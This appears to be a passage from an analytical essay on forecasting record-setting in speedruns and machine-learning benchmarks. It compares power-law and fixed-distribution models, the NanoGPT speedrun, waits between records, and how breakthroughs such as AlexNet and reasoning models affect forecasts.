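Four improvements are too few to distinguish these curves, because individual improvements typically differ from the median by a factor of up to three in either direction. Even after ten improvements, the curves' error rates differ by only one percentage point. But the exponential curve never falls below 9.1%, while the power law has no such limit.

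Erdil and Sevilla also give a reason why the power law might not carry over from speedrunning to machine learning. They describe a possible "resource overhang", in which a newly popular game attracts far more people trying to beat the record than its difficulty requires. Improvements could follow a power law while the overhang lasts and then decay exponentially. A standard equation from the economics of research, in which the rate of improvement depends on the current record and the resources spent, can produce this pattern. But the equation fitted their speedrunning data poorly, so they doubt this explanation.

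### When the slope implies a floor

A power law has a floor exactly when the improvements add up to a finite total. With a slope of −2, the improvements are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1.65 times the first improvement. With a slope of −1/2, they are proportional to 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

Erdil and Sevilla find the dividing line by replacing the sum with an integral. With A = e^α, the total improvement by record T is approximately:

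A × (T^(β+1) − 1)/(β + 1)

If β is below −1, T^(β+1) shrinks towards zero and the total approaches A/(−β − 1). The logarithm of the record then falls by a finite amount, so the record stays above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the total grows without limit and the record approaches zero, though at exactly −1 the total is A × log T, which grows very slowly. The same reasoning applies to log-odds, where a finite total leaves the error rate above zero.

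In speedrunning, the estimated slope depended on how many records were used. Erdil and Sevilla found an average slope of −1.297 from the first ten records, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.514 to −1.081, entirely below −1. From the first 50 records, the average slope was −0.934, with an interval of −1.011 to −0.858, which includes −1. For a category whose first record is ten minutes, the two fits imply the following if every improvement is the median one:

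| | Fit to first 10 records | Fit to first 50 records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope | −1.297 | −0.934 |
| Record after 50 improvements | 6:49 | 6:34 |
| Record after 1,000 improvements | 6:17 | 4:36 |
| Eventual floor | 5:56 | None |

Someone with ten records per category would have concluded with apparent confidence that a floor exists, but the evidence for it disappeared when forty more records were added. The two forecasts differ by only 15 seconds after 50 improvements, so the change matters little within the range of the data. Erdil and Sevilla do not claim to know whether a typical speedrun has a floor above zero, because the slopes from the longer fit cluster so close to −1.

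A slope of −1 also connects this model to the fixed-distribution model. In repeated draws from one distribution, each record is typically about e (2.718) times rarer than the last, so a record that one attempt in 100 would match is typically followed by one that about one in 270 would match. Erdil and Sevilla worked out which distribution of attempts would make the improvements between such records follow a power law. For a slope of −1, the logarithms of the times must follow a Gumbel distribution, which has no lowest value, so the times can come arbitrarily close to zero, in agreement with the floor criterion. They do not think this explains speedrunning, because if attempts were drawn at a constant rate, the waits between records would grow much faster than they do.

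### Were benchmarks far from saturation?

Erdil and Sevilla infer from the benchmark slope of −0.573, which is well above −1, that benchmarks measured by error rates were "generally far from their optimal possible values". They expect most benchmarks to have a positive irreducible error, so the present pattern can't last, and they predict a change of regime as records approach that limit. They argue that the data show no sign of this change yet. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the research, states that the conclusion depends on assuming power-law decay.

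Comparing speedruns and benchmarks at the same stage gives the inference some support. Over their first ten records, speedruns had a slope of −1.297, so their improvements shrank much faster than those of benchmarks with a similar or smaller number of records. Benchmarks evidently didn't reach strongly diminishing returns as early as speedruns did.

But a slope above −1 is weak evidence that a floor is far away. Suppose a benchmark starts at an error rate of 20%, no system can get below 12%, and the part of the error above 12% shrinks by the median amounts from the fitted equation. After four improvements the record is 16.5%, and almost three-quarters of the remaining errors cannot be removed. Yet a power law fitted to these four improvements in log-odds has a slope of about −0.79, which implies no floor under the floor criterion. The criterion concerns an infinite sequence of records, and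 four improvements can look much the same whether the floor is near or far.

The average slope of −0.573 is less steep than in this example, so the typical benchmark was probably further from its floor. But the model fits one slope to all 254 benchmarks, so if a tenth of them had nearly reached their floors, the average would not show their steeper slopes. The finding that benchmarks don't need separate slopes is also weaker than it sounds, because the fit used an average of only 3.8 improvements per benchmark.

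Missing data can also make the slope misleadingly shallow, especially when the earliest records are missing. Suppose the true slope is −1.2, which implies a floor, but a website lacks the first five records. The sixth record then appears to be the first, and the slope over the next four improvements appears to be about −0.35. Many benchmarks are older than Papers with Code, so their histories there may well start late. If records are missing at random instead, the slope stays roughly the same, although the recorded improvements look larger because each combines several real ones.

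When error rates are low, the size of the test also limits how small a recorded improvement can be, however close the benchmark is to its floor. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a system with 20 mistakes can only be beaten by one with 19 or fewer, an improvement of at least 0.052 in log-odds. Smaller improvements may exist but can't appear as records.

The model counts records but not the time between them, so it doesn't use failed attempts, which would be the best evidence of a floor.

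### A longer series: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a machine-learning contest, has a record progression as long as those in video games. Contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible to an average log loss of 3.28 when predicting unseen text. They all use eight Nvidia H100 processors and the same text, but may change almost everything else about the training. *modded-nanogpt* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules and the dated records, starting with 45 minutes in May 2024. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, there were 82 records by April 2026, and training took less than a minute and a half.

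The score is a time, so the speedrunning equation applies directly. The table shows the average improvement over successive parts of the series. The data come from the dated list up to record 41 and METR's figure of 85.56 seconds for record 78.

| Records | Training time in minutes | Average reduction per record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 11 | 45 to 7.2 | 16.7% |
| 11 to 21 | 7.2 to 2.93 | 8.6% |
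| 21 to 31 | 3.01 to 2.66 | 1.3% |
| 31 to 41 | 2.66 to 2.35 | 1.2% |
| 41 to 78 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 1.3% |

Record 21 has two times because the organisers changed the timing rules and software after it was set, which added almost 3% to its time. That is more than twice the typical improvement at this stage. A forecaster who overlooked the change would have thought the next three records were slower than record 21.

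The improvements shrank quickly at first and then stopped shrinking. METR likewise finds that the average proportional improvement has been steady since about record 19, with no record improving the time by more than 8%. Neither a power law nor exponential decay predicts this pattern.

The origin of the ideas may explain the change. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI system. Most of the first 20 used or adapted existing techniques, and only one used a technique invented for the contest, an optimisation method called Muon. A third of the later records used new inventions. Contestants could at first draw on years of published research, but once they had used the most valuable of it, they had to find new ideas themselves.

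Finding those ideas has not come to require noticeably more work. METR interviewed two contestants, who between them held 25 records, and asked another AI system to estimate the work behind each record. METR estimates that each 1% improvement since record 19 has taken about 16 hours of work, with no clear trend. Both contestants said that good ideas were getting harder to find, but that improvements in their own tools and intuition offset this. The figure is rough because the estimates from the code matched the contestants' own only weakly. METR calls the stability surprising, doubts that it will last over a wider range, and expects the long-run curve to be closer to a power law.

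The result of the floor criterion also depends heavily on how many improvements have been recorded when it is applied. Fitting the speedrunning equation to the first 20 improvements gives a slope of about −0.70, which implies no floor. Fitting it to the first 40 gives about −1.31, which implies a floor of roughly 44 seconds if the time continues from record 41 along the median curve. In video games, by contrast, adding records made the slope shallower. Extending the 40-improvement fit to record 78, and allowing for average improvements being larger than median ones, gives a forecast of about 103 seconds. The actual time was 85.56 seconds. The fit is uncertain enough to allow a miss of this size, so the first 40 improvements provide little information about the next 37.

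A large improvement can follow a plateau. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had already applied a long list of optimisations, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds within about three months. The plateau could have suggested a floor. The three records set in May 2025 had each improved the time by less than 1%, so extrapolating from them would have been far too pessimistic.

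Counting records is also an awkward way to measure progress. The contest's second track, for a larger model, started at 5.8 hours. Its first new record, in January 2025, cut this by 92% to 29.3 minutes, because the organisers scaled up what contestants had learned on the first track, where a comparable gain had taken 19 improvements. Someone who fitted a power law to the second track would count all this progress as one improvement, and the next one was only 4%.

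Improvements of about 1% per record are small enough for measurement noise to matter. The rules require contestants to show, over repeated runs, that they meet the loss target, but the organisers waived this test for changes that only made the software faster. Later testing showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had slightly missed the target, with a loss of 3.281. Jordan and colleagues kept these records because the fault probably lay in a change the organisers had made. The four records make up a tenth of the 40-improvement fit and include two of its smallest improvements.

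A submission from May 2026 shows how much work such a small improvement can take. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which failed, before one lowered the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. Times on their test machine varied by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds between runs, so they needed about ten runs of each version to be sure of a gain of just over half a second. Training for 30 fewer steps with no other change would have saved three times as much time, but the model then missed the loss target.

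METR ran into the same problem when it had AI systems work on the code from record 78, at a cost of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recorded better scores during their runs, but the improvement disappeared when METR retested their final code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, roughly the size of one ordinary record. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of that gain, because some changes were tuned too closely to the exact loss target.

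*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* expects tasks that take a fixed amount of time, such as loading data, to take up a growing share of the total as training gets faster. It therefore recommends also measuring the number of calculations and the amount of text that training requires. It accepts that progress will eventually reach a limit, but considers it possible that efficiency will first improve by several more orders of magnitude. If so, the fixed tasks could cause the record time to level off while training methods are still getting better.

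## When the next record will come

The equation for the size of improvements is based on the number of records rather than the number of days, so a forecast for a particular date also needs a model of the time between records.

### Waits in the fixed-distribution model

Under the fixed-distribution model, attempt n is a record with probability 1/n, so records become rarer as attempts accumulate. Erdil and Sevilla sketch a proof that N_i^(1/i) approaches e, about 2.718, as i increases, where N_i is the number of the attempt that sets the i-th record. Each record therefore takes roughly e times as many attempts as the last.

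Suppose attempt N has just set a record, and N is large. By the survival rule n/(n + m), the ratio of the next record's attempt number to N exceeds r with probability 1/r. The average natural logarithm of this ratio is the integral of log(1 + x)/(1 + x)² from zero to infinity, which equals 1. Each record therefore adds 1 on average to the logarithm of the attempt number, which corresponds to multiplying the attempt number by e. Successive ratios are almost independent, so their average logarithm approaches 1 over a long series of records.

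The wait for the next record is much less predictable than the long series of records. Nine times in ten, the next record's attempt number is between 1.05 and 20 times the current one's. Krug writes that, in one sense, records can be predicted "only with hindsight". If attempt 1,000 sets a record, the previous record came at attempt 500 on average, but if attempt 500 sets a record, the average attempt number of the next one is infinite.

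If people make attempts at a constant rate, waits in days also grow by a factor of about e. If the first wait were one week and each later wait were longer by exactly this factor, the tenth wait would be 155 years. Erdil and Sevilla find no such growth in speedrunning or on benchmarks, where waits are constant or grow at most slowly and linearly. They ran no statistical test because they considered this obvious from the data.

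Erdil and Sevilla are clearly right to reject a fixed distribution of attempts for speedrunning. Every category they studied had at least 50 records, and a fixed distribution would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts before the expected number of records reached 50. The NanoGPT speedrun, with 82 records in about two years, rules out the model just as firmly for one machine-learning contest. The case is weaker for ordinary benchmarks, which had fewer than five records on average in their data. A fixed distribution would be expected to produce five records in about 80 attempts, a plausible number for a popular benchmark. Each benchmark also has only three or four waits between records, and the waits vary so much that it is hard to tell whether they are growing.

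### More attempts every year

The fixed-distribution model can still produce a steady flow of records if attempts grow fast enough. If the number of attempts per year doubles annually, so does the running total. The next record typically requires the total to grow by a factor of e, which takes 1/ln 2, or 1.44, years. Records would keep coming at this average interval indefinitely. Any given year would have a one-half chance of bringing at least one record, but the average would be 0.69 records per year because some years bring several.

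AI companies have recently raised their own best scores much more often than that. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight companies did so on 20 benchmarks between 2023 and 2026, to get a realistic release schedule for a simulation. The median wait was between 2.5 and 3.3 months, depending on the type of benchmark. By company, it ranged from 2.6 months for OpenAI to 4.8 for Meta.

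These are waits for each company's own record, so they don't show how often the overall record fell. They also somewhat understate how long a forecaster should expect to wait, because Dave and colleagues counted only completed waits and stopped counting on three old benchmarks once leading companies had stopped advancing the overall record. Still, to get a new best score every three months by drawing more often from a fixed distribution, a company would have to increase its attempts about 55-fold every year. Even a wait of six months would require more than a sevenfold increase every year, so it is more plausible that newer models are better.

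Berdahl and colleagues tested the growing-effort explanation on their 171 record progressions. If attempts grow exponentially, the waits between records should follow an exponential distribution, in which long waits quickly become rare. They rejected this distribution for about 35% of the progressions. They could not reject it for the rest, but a test on as few as ten waits can easily miss a difference. The fitted growth rates were at most 0.8%, which they consider small, and they conclude that something besides population growth must be involved.

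The rates have no stated unit of time and mean little without one. At 0.8% a year, the average wait for a record would be 125 years, so the unit for most of these series was probably a day. But growth of 0.8% a day multiplies the number of attempts by 18 each year. Even for a sports record to fall once every three years, the number of attempts would have to grow by about 40% a year. The conclusion therefore holds, but because the required growth is implausibly fast, not because it is small.

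*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) suggests why attempts might multiply so quickly. It models ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. N ingredients allow 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. If researchers added one ingredient a year and evaluated all the new recipes, they would set a record every 1.44 years on average.

Erdil and Sevilla describe constant waits between records as Jones's result, but Jones assumes that the number of ingredients grows exponentially, which makes records come increasingly fast. As evidence, Jones uses patents as a rough measure of improvements on the state of the art. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones acknowledges that legal changes may have affected what counts as a patent. The patent counts also cover a whole economy, where the variety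 of products can expand, so they may be weak evidence about a fixed set of test questions.

Nobody can test 2^N recipes one by one. Jones suggests that researchers may be able to dismiss most bad combinations immediately, such as chicken ice cream, an example from the economist George Akerlof. But then nobody can count the attempts. Erdil and Sevilla object that a modeller who can freely choose both the growth in attempts and the attempt distribution can fit any record progression, by adjusting the number of attempts to match the dates and the distribution to match the sizes of the improvements. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the model. This objection is much weaker when someone has counted the attempts independently.

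### Forecasts eight weeks ahead

For their own speedrunning forecasts, Erdil and Sevilla modelled the waits directly, without assuming anything about attempts. They fitted this equation separately to each category, using at least 15 records:

log(time from record t to record t+1) = ζ + γt + random error

If γ is zero, the typical wait stays the same. If γ is 1, each wait is typically e times as long as the last, as in the fixed-distribution model with a constant rate of attempts. When the estimate of γ was positive, Erdil and Sevilla used the equation to simulate future waits. Otherwise the equation would have predicted shorter and shorter waits, so they drew future waits at random from the category's past ones. They call this method crude but found it worked well.

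They then combined the simulated waits with a power law for the size of improvements, also fitted to each category separately. They forecast what the record would be eight weeks after each record between the 15th and the 45th in all 25 categories. The root-mean-square error was 3.17%, about a fifth lower than the no-change baseline's 3.99% (p < 10⁻⁶).

The choice of starting dates probably helped the model, because every forecast began on the day of a new record. If records come in bursts, another one is more likely in the eight weeks after such a day than in the eight weeks after an ordinary day. The no-change baseline would therefore do better on dates chosen at random. Many of the eight-week periods also overlap, so the forecasts are not independent and the p-value may be too small.

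Erdil and Sevilla did not run such a test for machine learning, and they list the timing of new machine-learning records as future work. They could not have applied their method to the benchmark data unchanged, because it needs 15 records and the longest benchmark series had 14.

### Waits counted in attempts

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) measure the wait between records in attempts instead of days, so an increase in the rate of attempts can't explain their results. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains.

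| Domain | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| Artificial intelligence | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical prediction contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| TopCoder data-science contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| MATLAB programming contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
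| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

In all nine domains, the waits are heavy-tailed: most are short, but a few are so long that they contain most of the attempts. The probability of a wait of length w falls roughly as w⁻² or w⁻³. The fixed-distribution model also produces very long waits, so the heavy tails alone don't contradict it. Not every benchmark looks punctuated when plotted against time. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 record curves by shape, and the largest group, with 460 curves, most resembled continuous growth.

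The number of records is harder to reconcile with a fixed distribution, because it grows faster than ln n in every domain, though more slowly than n. In the MATLAB contests, for example, programmers spent a week on a hard computational problem. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 6% of entries took the lead. Contests averaged about 2,500 entries, so each typically had around 150 records, while a fixed distribution would have produced about eight.

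The evidence from artificial intelligence is weaker. The data come from Papers with Code and average only 27 attempts per task, too few to show clearly how the number of records grows in the long run. The site also lacks many failures, because researchers are less likely to publish a method that falls short of the record. Leaving out failures raises the proportion of records among the remaining attempts, so even a fixed distribution could appear to produce too many records. This problem is smaller in the MATLAB and Kaggle data, because the organisers log submissions whether or not they succeed.

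Yin and Wang also find that the more attempts there have been since the last record, the more additional attempts it tends to take to set the next one. In the fixed-distribution model, the two numbers are unrelated.

### Radical and incremental attempts

To explain these patterns, Yin and Wang propose a model with two kinds of attempt. A solution has a very large number of components, each scored between 0 and 1, and its overall score is a weighted sum of the component scores. A radical attempt draws new random scores for every component. An incremental attempt copies the record-holding solution and draws a new score for just one component. If the new score is higher, the attempt sets a record, and the next incremental attempt moves on to another component. Otherwise, the next one draws another score for the same component.

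The number of records depends on how long each component takes to improve. After j tries, a component's original score is one of j + 1 random draws, so the probability that it is still the best is 1/(j + 1). The average number of tries needed to beat it is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... This sum grows without limit, but a series of n attempts allows at most n terms, which add up to about ln n. If each record takes about ln n attempts, there are about n/ln n records. Radical attempts are draws from a fixed distribution, so they add only about ln n more.

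If scores came from a fixed distribution, increasing the number of attempts from a thousand to a million would roughly double the number of records. In Yin and Wang's model, there would be about 500 times as many records. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, there would be a thousand times as many.

The mix of attempts affects how many records there are, but not how the number grows with n. If half of the attempts are incremental, a long series has about half as many records as it would if all were. Yin and Wang therefore expect the same long-run pattern in any field where people make both kinds of attempt. In the model, there is always another component to improve, but on a benchmark the pattern must eventually end because a test with a fixed number of questions has a limited number of possible scores.

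Miu and colleagues found direct evidence for the two kinds of attempt by comparing each entry's computer code with the leader's. Small modifications of the previous leader outnumbered new approaches by 16 to 1 among entries that took the lead, but by only between 2 and 3 to 1 among all entries, so new approaches failed more often. When new approaches succeeded, however, they improved the score about 11 times as much as small modifications did, on average. They therefore accounted for roughly 40% of the total improvement despite setting only one record in 17, so a forecaster could predict the number of records correctly and still be badly wrong about the score.

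### Visible and hidden solutions

If the model is right, records should come faster when competitors can see the best solution, because they can then improve it one component at a time. The MATLAB contests allow a test of this, because everyone could see all the code from the start in the first six contests, but the organisers hid it for the first two days of the later 13.

Yin and Wang compared the hidden phase with the same period in the fully open contests and with the open phase of the same contest. They report about 2.3 times as many records when solutions were visible. The comparison between contests is open to doubt because the problems differed and the open contests were earlier. The comparison within contests avoids these differences and is also the more demanding test, since the leading solution usually gets harder to beat as a contest goes on.

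But visibility may produce many records that hardly improve the score, because anyone who can copy the leader's code can set a record with a tiny change. Having 2.3 times as many records therefore does not mean that the score improves 2.3 times as much.

When solutions are hidden, only the record holder can work directly on the best one. The model predicts that after n attempts, the record holder's chance of success falls as 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls as 1/n. Between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth attempt, the record holder's chance would halve, while a rival's would fall to a hundredth of its earlier value. Yin and Wang find a similar divergence in closed data-science contests. Skill may also contribute to it, since the teams that hold records are likely to be the most skilful.

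Yin and Wang expect the same effects among AI companies, depending on whether the companies publish their models, but they did not test this. If they are right, the waits between records on older benchmarks, where researchers often shared their code, may be a poor guide to the waits on benchmarks where the leading models are secret.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In Yin and Wang's model, a forecaster needs to know both the total number of attempts, n, and the number since the last record, Q. The probability that the record survives w more attempts is approximately:

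n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

The left-hand fraction is the probability that no radical attempt beats the record, and is the same as in the fixed-distribution model. The right-hand fraction is the probability that no incremental attempt beats it. It has the same form, but its count restarts after every record because the search moves to a new component.

Suppose a benchmark has had 1,000 attempts. If the current record was set 10 attempts ago, the model gives a median wait of about 10 more attempts until the next record. If it was set 200 attempts ago, the median wait is about 150 more. If scores came from a fixed distribution, the median would be 1,000 in both cases. Under the model, as long as the current record is recent compared with the length of the whole series, it has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has already stood.

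The rule allows short-term forecasts, but not precise ones. In the example with 10 attempts since the last record, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the record will stand for more than 160 further attempts. The rule also gives a number of attempts, not a date. Yin and Wang's evidence for it is a correlation across past data, and they don't report testing how accurately it predicts later records.

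Long-term forecasts are harder. Yin and Wang find that the variance of the number of records grows roughly as the square of the mean (in their model, a little more slowly, by a factor of ln n). The standard deviation therefore stays at roughly the same percentage of the mean however many attempts there are. If it is 5 when tasks average 10 records, it will be about 50 when they average 100. If records were independent events, the variance would be no larger than the mean, so the standard deviation at an average of 100 records would be at most 10.

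Yin and Wang attribute this spread to early luck, because bursts of records lead to more bursts and long waits to more long waits. But lasting differences between tasks would produce the same results. If some tasks offered twice as many opportunities for improvement as others, their record counts would differ by a factor of two however long people kept trying. A long wait would also predict another, because it would usually mean the task was hard.

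The two explanations have different consequences for forecasting. If early luck is responsible, a rapid run of records may slow down at any time, and a longer history helps only a little. If tasks differ permanently, each benchmark's own history becomes a better guide as it grows, and a random-effects model of the waits between records could combine that history with data from other benchmarks.

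## The assumption that no breakthrough occurs

Sevilla and Lindbloom limited their forecasts to a future without breakthroughs, and most record models need a similar condition. It can mean at least three things:

- The attempt distribution stays fixed.
- The attempt distribution keeps improving at its past rate.
- No single improvement is larger than the model's predicted range allows.

Whichever meaning the forecaster chooses, the argument from past records to future scores needs three premises:

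1. Past records reveal, within some margin of error, the process that produced them.
2. The same process will produce future records.
3. The forecaster knows roughly how many attempts people will make.

Assuming that no breakthrough occurs is meant to guarantee that the process generating the scores stays the same. It does not make a short series of records more informative or help the forecaster estimate how many people will attempt the benchmark.

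If "the same process" means a fixed distribution, the premise is false even in ordinary years, because researchers learn from each other's work. Steady improvement is more plausible, but the past rate is an average over years that may include breakthroughs. A forecaster who extends it is assuming that breakthroughs will keep coming at their usual rate, which is almost the opposite of assuming that none will occur. The condition on the size of improvements is the weakest of the three, because it lets attempts improve for any reason as long as no single improvement is unusually large by past standards.

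### ImageNet in 2012

From 2010, ImageNet's organisers held an annual contest in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A system had five guesses per photograph and made an error only if all five were wrong. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that nobody entered a deep-learning system in 2010 or 2011. In 2012 one team entered a deep neural network called AlexNet and won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

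*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists every team's best result, so it shows the attempt distribution as well as the record. That distribution was already improving without deep learning. None of the five teams that used older methods in 2012 beat the previous year's record error of 25.8%, but all five were among the nine best of the 20 results that such methods had produced since 2010. If all 20 had come from one distribution, the chance of this would be 0.8%. One laboratory at the University of Tokyo reduced its error from 44.6% to 36.0% to 26.2% in three years. The categories changed somewhat between these contests, and weak teams may have dropped out, though a change in who enters also changes the attempt distribution.

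The table shows forecasts that assume steady improvement instead. Each one extends a straight line in log-odds through the winning error rates of the years named.

| Year | Winning error rate | Forecast from 2010–2011 | Forecast from 2010 and 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 23.5% | |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 21.4% | 12.2% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 19.4% | 8.9% |

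The line that includes AlexNet forecasts much better because its slope includes the breakthrough in the normal rate of progress. Two points are far too few to justify either line, but a forecaster with a longer series would face the same choice about whether to include a breakthrough.

AlexNet's improvement was not an outlier in size. Given the first two winning results, Erdil and Sevilla's equation forecasts a median error rate of about 23% for the next record, with a 95% range from roughly 9% to 25.5%. It gives an improvement as large as AlexNet's about a one-in-ten chance. In log-odds, AlexNet's improvement of 0.57 was slightly smaller than the 0.61 of the 2014 winner, which was another deep network. Nobody could have made this forecast in 2011, however, because the equation was fitted to benchmark results up to 2021, most of them from the deep-learning era.

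The 2013 results are much better evidence that something had changed. Most teams used deep networks, and nine of the 18 that entered the classification task beat AlexNet's error rate. If the attempt distribution had stayed fixed since 2010, the chance of at least nine of the 18 beating the best of the 21 earlier results would be about one in 4,400. The contest also attracted 24 teams that year, more than in the previous three years combined, so a forecast based on the old number of attempts would have been wrong too.

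### Whether the forecast can be refuted

Suppose a forecaster in 2011 had given the record error rate on ImageNet a 95% chance of staying above 20% for another year if no breakthrough occurred. After AlexNet got below 20%, the forecaster could have said that it was a breakthrough and that the forecast therefore didn't apply. The forecaster could have said the same about any other system that got below 20%. If every miss counts as a breakthrough, no result can refute the forecast, so it is of little use.

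The objection applies mainly to records that are better than expected. If a new record was forecast as likely and none is set, a breakthrough doesn't explain the error, except perhaps when one elsewhere has drawn researchers away from the benchmark.

One reply is to fix the condition in advance, in terms that someone can check without looking at the score. Whether a miss counts against the forecast then depends on the wording. "Nobody invents a new method" would have held for ImageNet in 2012, because AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that already existed. A forecaster who chose that wording would have had to accept the miss. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes three pioneers of deep learning recalling that mainstream researchers had largely abandoned such networks. "Nobody enters a type of system that was absent from earlier contests" would have failed,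 excusing the miss.

A forecast that assumes no breakthrough can still be tested after one occurs, because some people usually keep using the old methods for a while. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the best error rate without AlexNet was 26.2%, whereas the trend from the previous two years implied 23.5%. The trend therefore overestimated the error rate of AlexNet, which won, and underestimated everyone else's. This test soon stops working, because researchers switch to the new method and those still using the old ones are no longer typical.

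A forecaster can instead drop the condition that no breakthrough occurs and have the forecast scored whatever happens. The forecaster then has to estimate how likely a breakthrough is and how it would affect the record. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a breakthrough within a year, and the record would have an 80% chance of passing some level if one occurred. If the chance without a breakthrough is 50%, the overall chance is 51.5%, so the condition hardly matters. If the chance without a breakthrough is 2%, the overall chance is 5.9%, and breakthroughs account for about two-thirds of it. A forecaster can therefore ignore rare breakthroughs when predicting typical progress but needs to account for them when predicting extreme scores.

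The model's predicted range can be tested on many benchmarks together, even if a breakthrough is defined by the size of an improvement. That definition looks circular, since any improvement far above the forecast counts as a breakthrough rather than an error. But if the range is meant to cover 95% of outcomes, about one improvement in 40 should be above it. If one in ten is, the model is wrong, even if those improvements are called breakthroughs.

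### How often records jump

Erdil and Sevilla did not remove breakthroughs from their data, so the random error in their equation already includes those that happened on their benchmarks. This error has a standard deviation of about 1 on a logarithmic scale, so an improvement has a 95% chance of being between about 1/7.4 and 7.4 times the median. If the record is a 20% error rate and the median improvement is 0.1 in log-odds, the next record has a 95% chance of being between 19.8% and 10.7%.

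They conclude that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible, and that an improvement ten times the usual size should happen at most about once in 50 improvements. The variance they estimated implies about one in 60. They also checked the model's actual errors and found that roughly 2% were off by a factor of 7.4. If this is 2% of the 254 hidden improvements, it is only about five cases, so the true frequency could easily be half or double that.

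If one improvement in 50 is a tenfold jump, the 1,552 improvements in the dataset would include about 30 such jumps, or one for every 14 benchmarks. Tenfold jumps are more frequent when each improvement is compared with the previous one instead of the median, because the previous one may itself have been unusually small. Under the fitted equation, the fourth improvement on a benchmark has about a one-in-20 chance of being at least ten times the third. Comparing neighbouring improvements gives about three times as many jumps as comparing each improvement with the trend.

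A jump can leave the later rate of progress unchanged. A trend break, in which slow progress is followed by a long period of faster progress, causes larger errors because every later forecast is too pessimistic. Erdil and Sevilla saw such breaks in only a few of their 25 speedrunning series, and never two in one series. If "a few" means three or four, there was about one break for every 400 to 600 records. Erdil and Sevilla also tried models in which a series switches between hidden states, such as slow and fast progress, but these did no better than the simple regression. With so few breaks, they could not test any model of when the next one will happen. Benchmark series are too short to show whether breaks are as rare in them.

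Ott and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that progress on benchmarks was "prone to unforeseen bursts", and 22% of the record curves they sorted by shape were in the group that stayed flat at first and rose sharply later. That percentage is not an estimate of how often breakthroughs happen, because the sorting algorithm put every curve into one of three groups, even if it fitted none of them well. Rescaling the curves also hides the size of a burst, since a late rise from 90% to 91% looks the same as one from 50% to 90% if each was most of the progress on its benchmark. And nobody had made forecasts for these benchmarks, so "unforeseen" describes only how the curves look in hindsight.

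Their map of language benchmarks shows modest improvements until 2018, then a slight clustering of large ones around 2018 and 2019. Erdil and Sevilla's model leaves out this clustering. It treats the random errors as independent, so a jump on one benchmark doesn't make a jump on another more likely. If one new method raises scores on many benchmarks at once, the model may get the average frequency of jumps right but badly underestimate the risk for a whole set of forecasts. A forecaster with 50 benchmarks might see no jumps for several years and then a dozen in a few months.

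### Reasoning models in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models are now called reasoning models. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per question, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 9.3%, a preview version of o1 44.6% and the full version 74.4%.

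If 9.3% was the first record, Erdil and Sevilla's equation gives a median forecast of about 11% for the next one, with a 95% range ending just below 46%. The preview version's score is barely inside this range, and the full version's is far outside it. OpenAI published both scores on the same day, so whether the improvement was an outlier depends on which score counts as the next record. The calculation is rough because OpenAI compared only its own models, and another company's model may have held the record.

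The size of the jump varied by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the preview version scored 73.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. In log-odds, this improvement was about half as large as the one on the AIME.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted results up to six months ahead. On three of the measures, the best overall choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, where models get only five attempts at unusual programming tasks and no outside tools, one straight line fitted best. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can train models more easily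 because they can check answers automatically.

By these results, reasoning models caused the kind of trend break that was rare in speedrunning. Epoch AI estimates that the scores of the leading reasoning models rise by 14 points a year on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and those of other models by 6. The record on the index was 130 in June 2024. At 6 points a year it would have reached about 142 by June 2026, but it reached 162.5. The difference of about 20 points is roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model in June 2024, and GPT-5.

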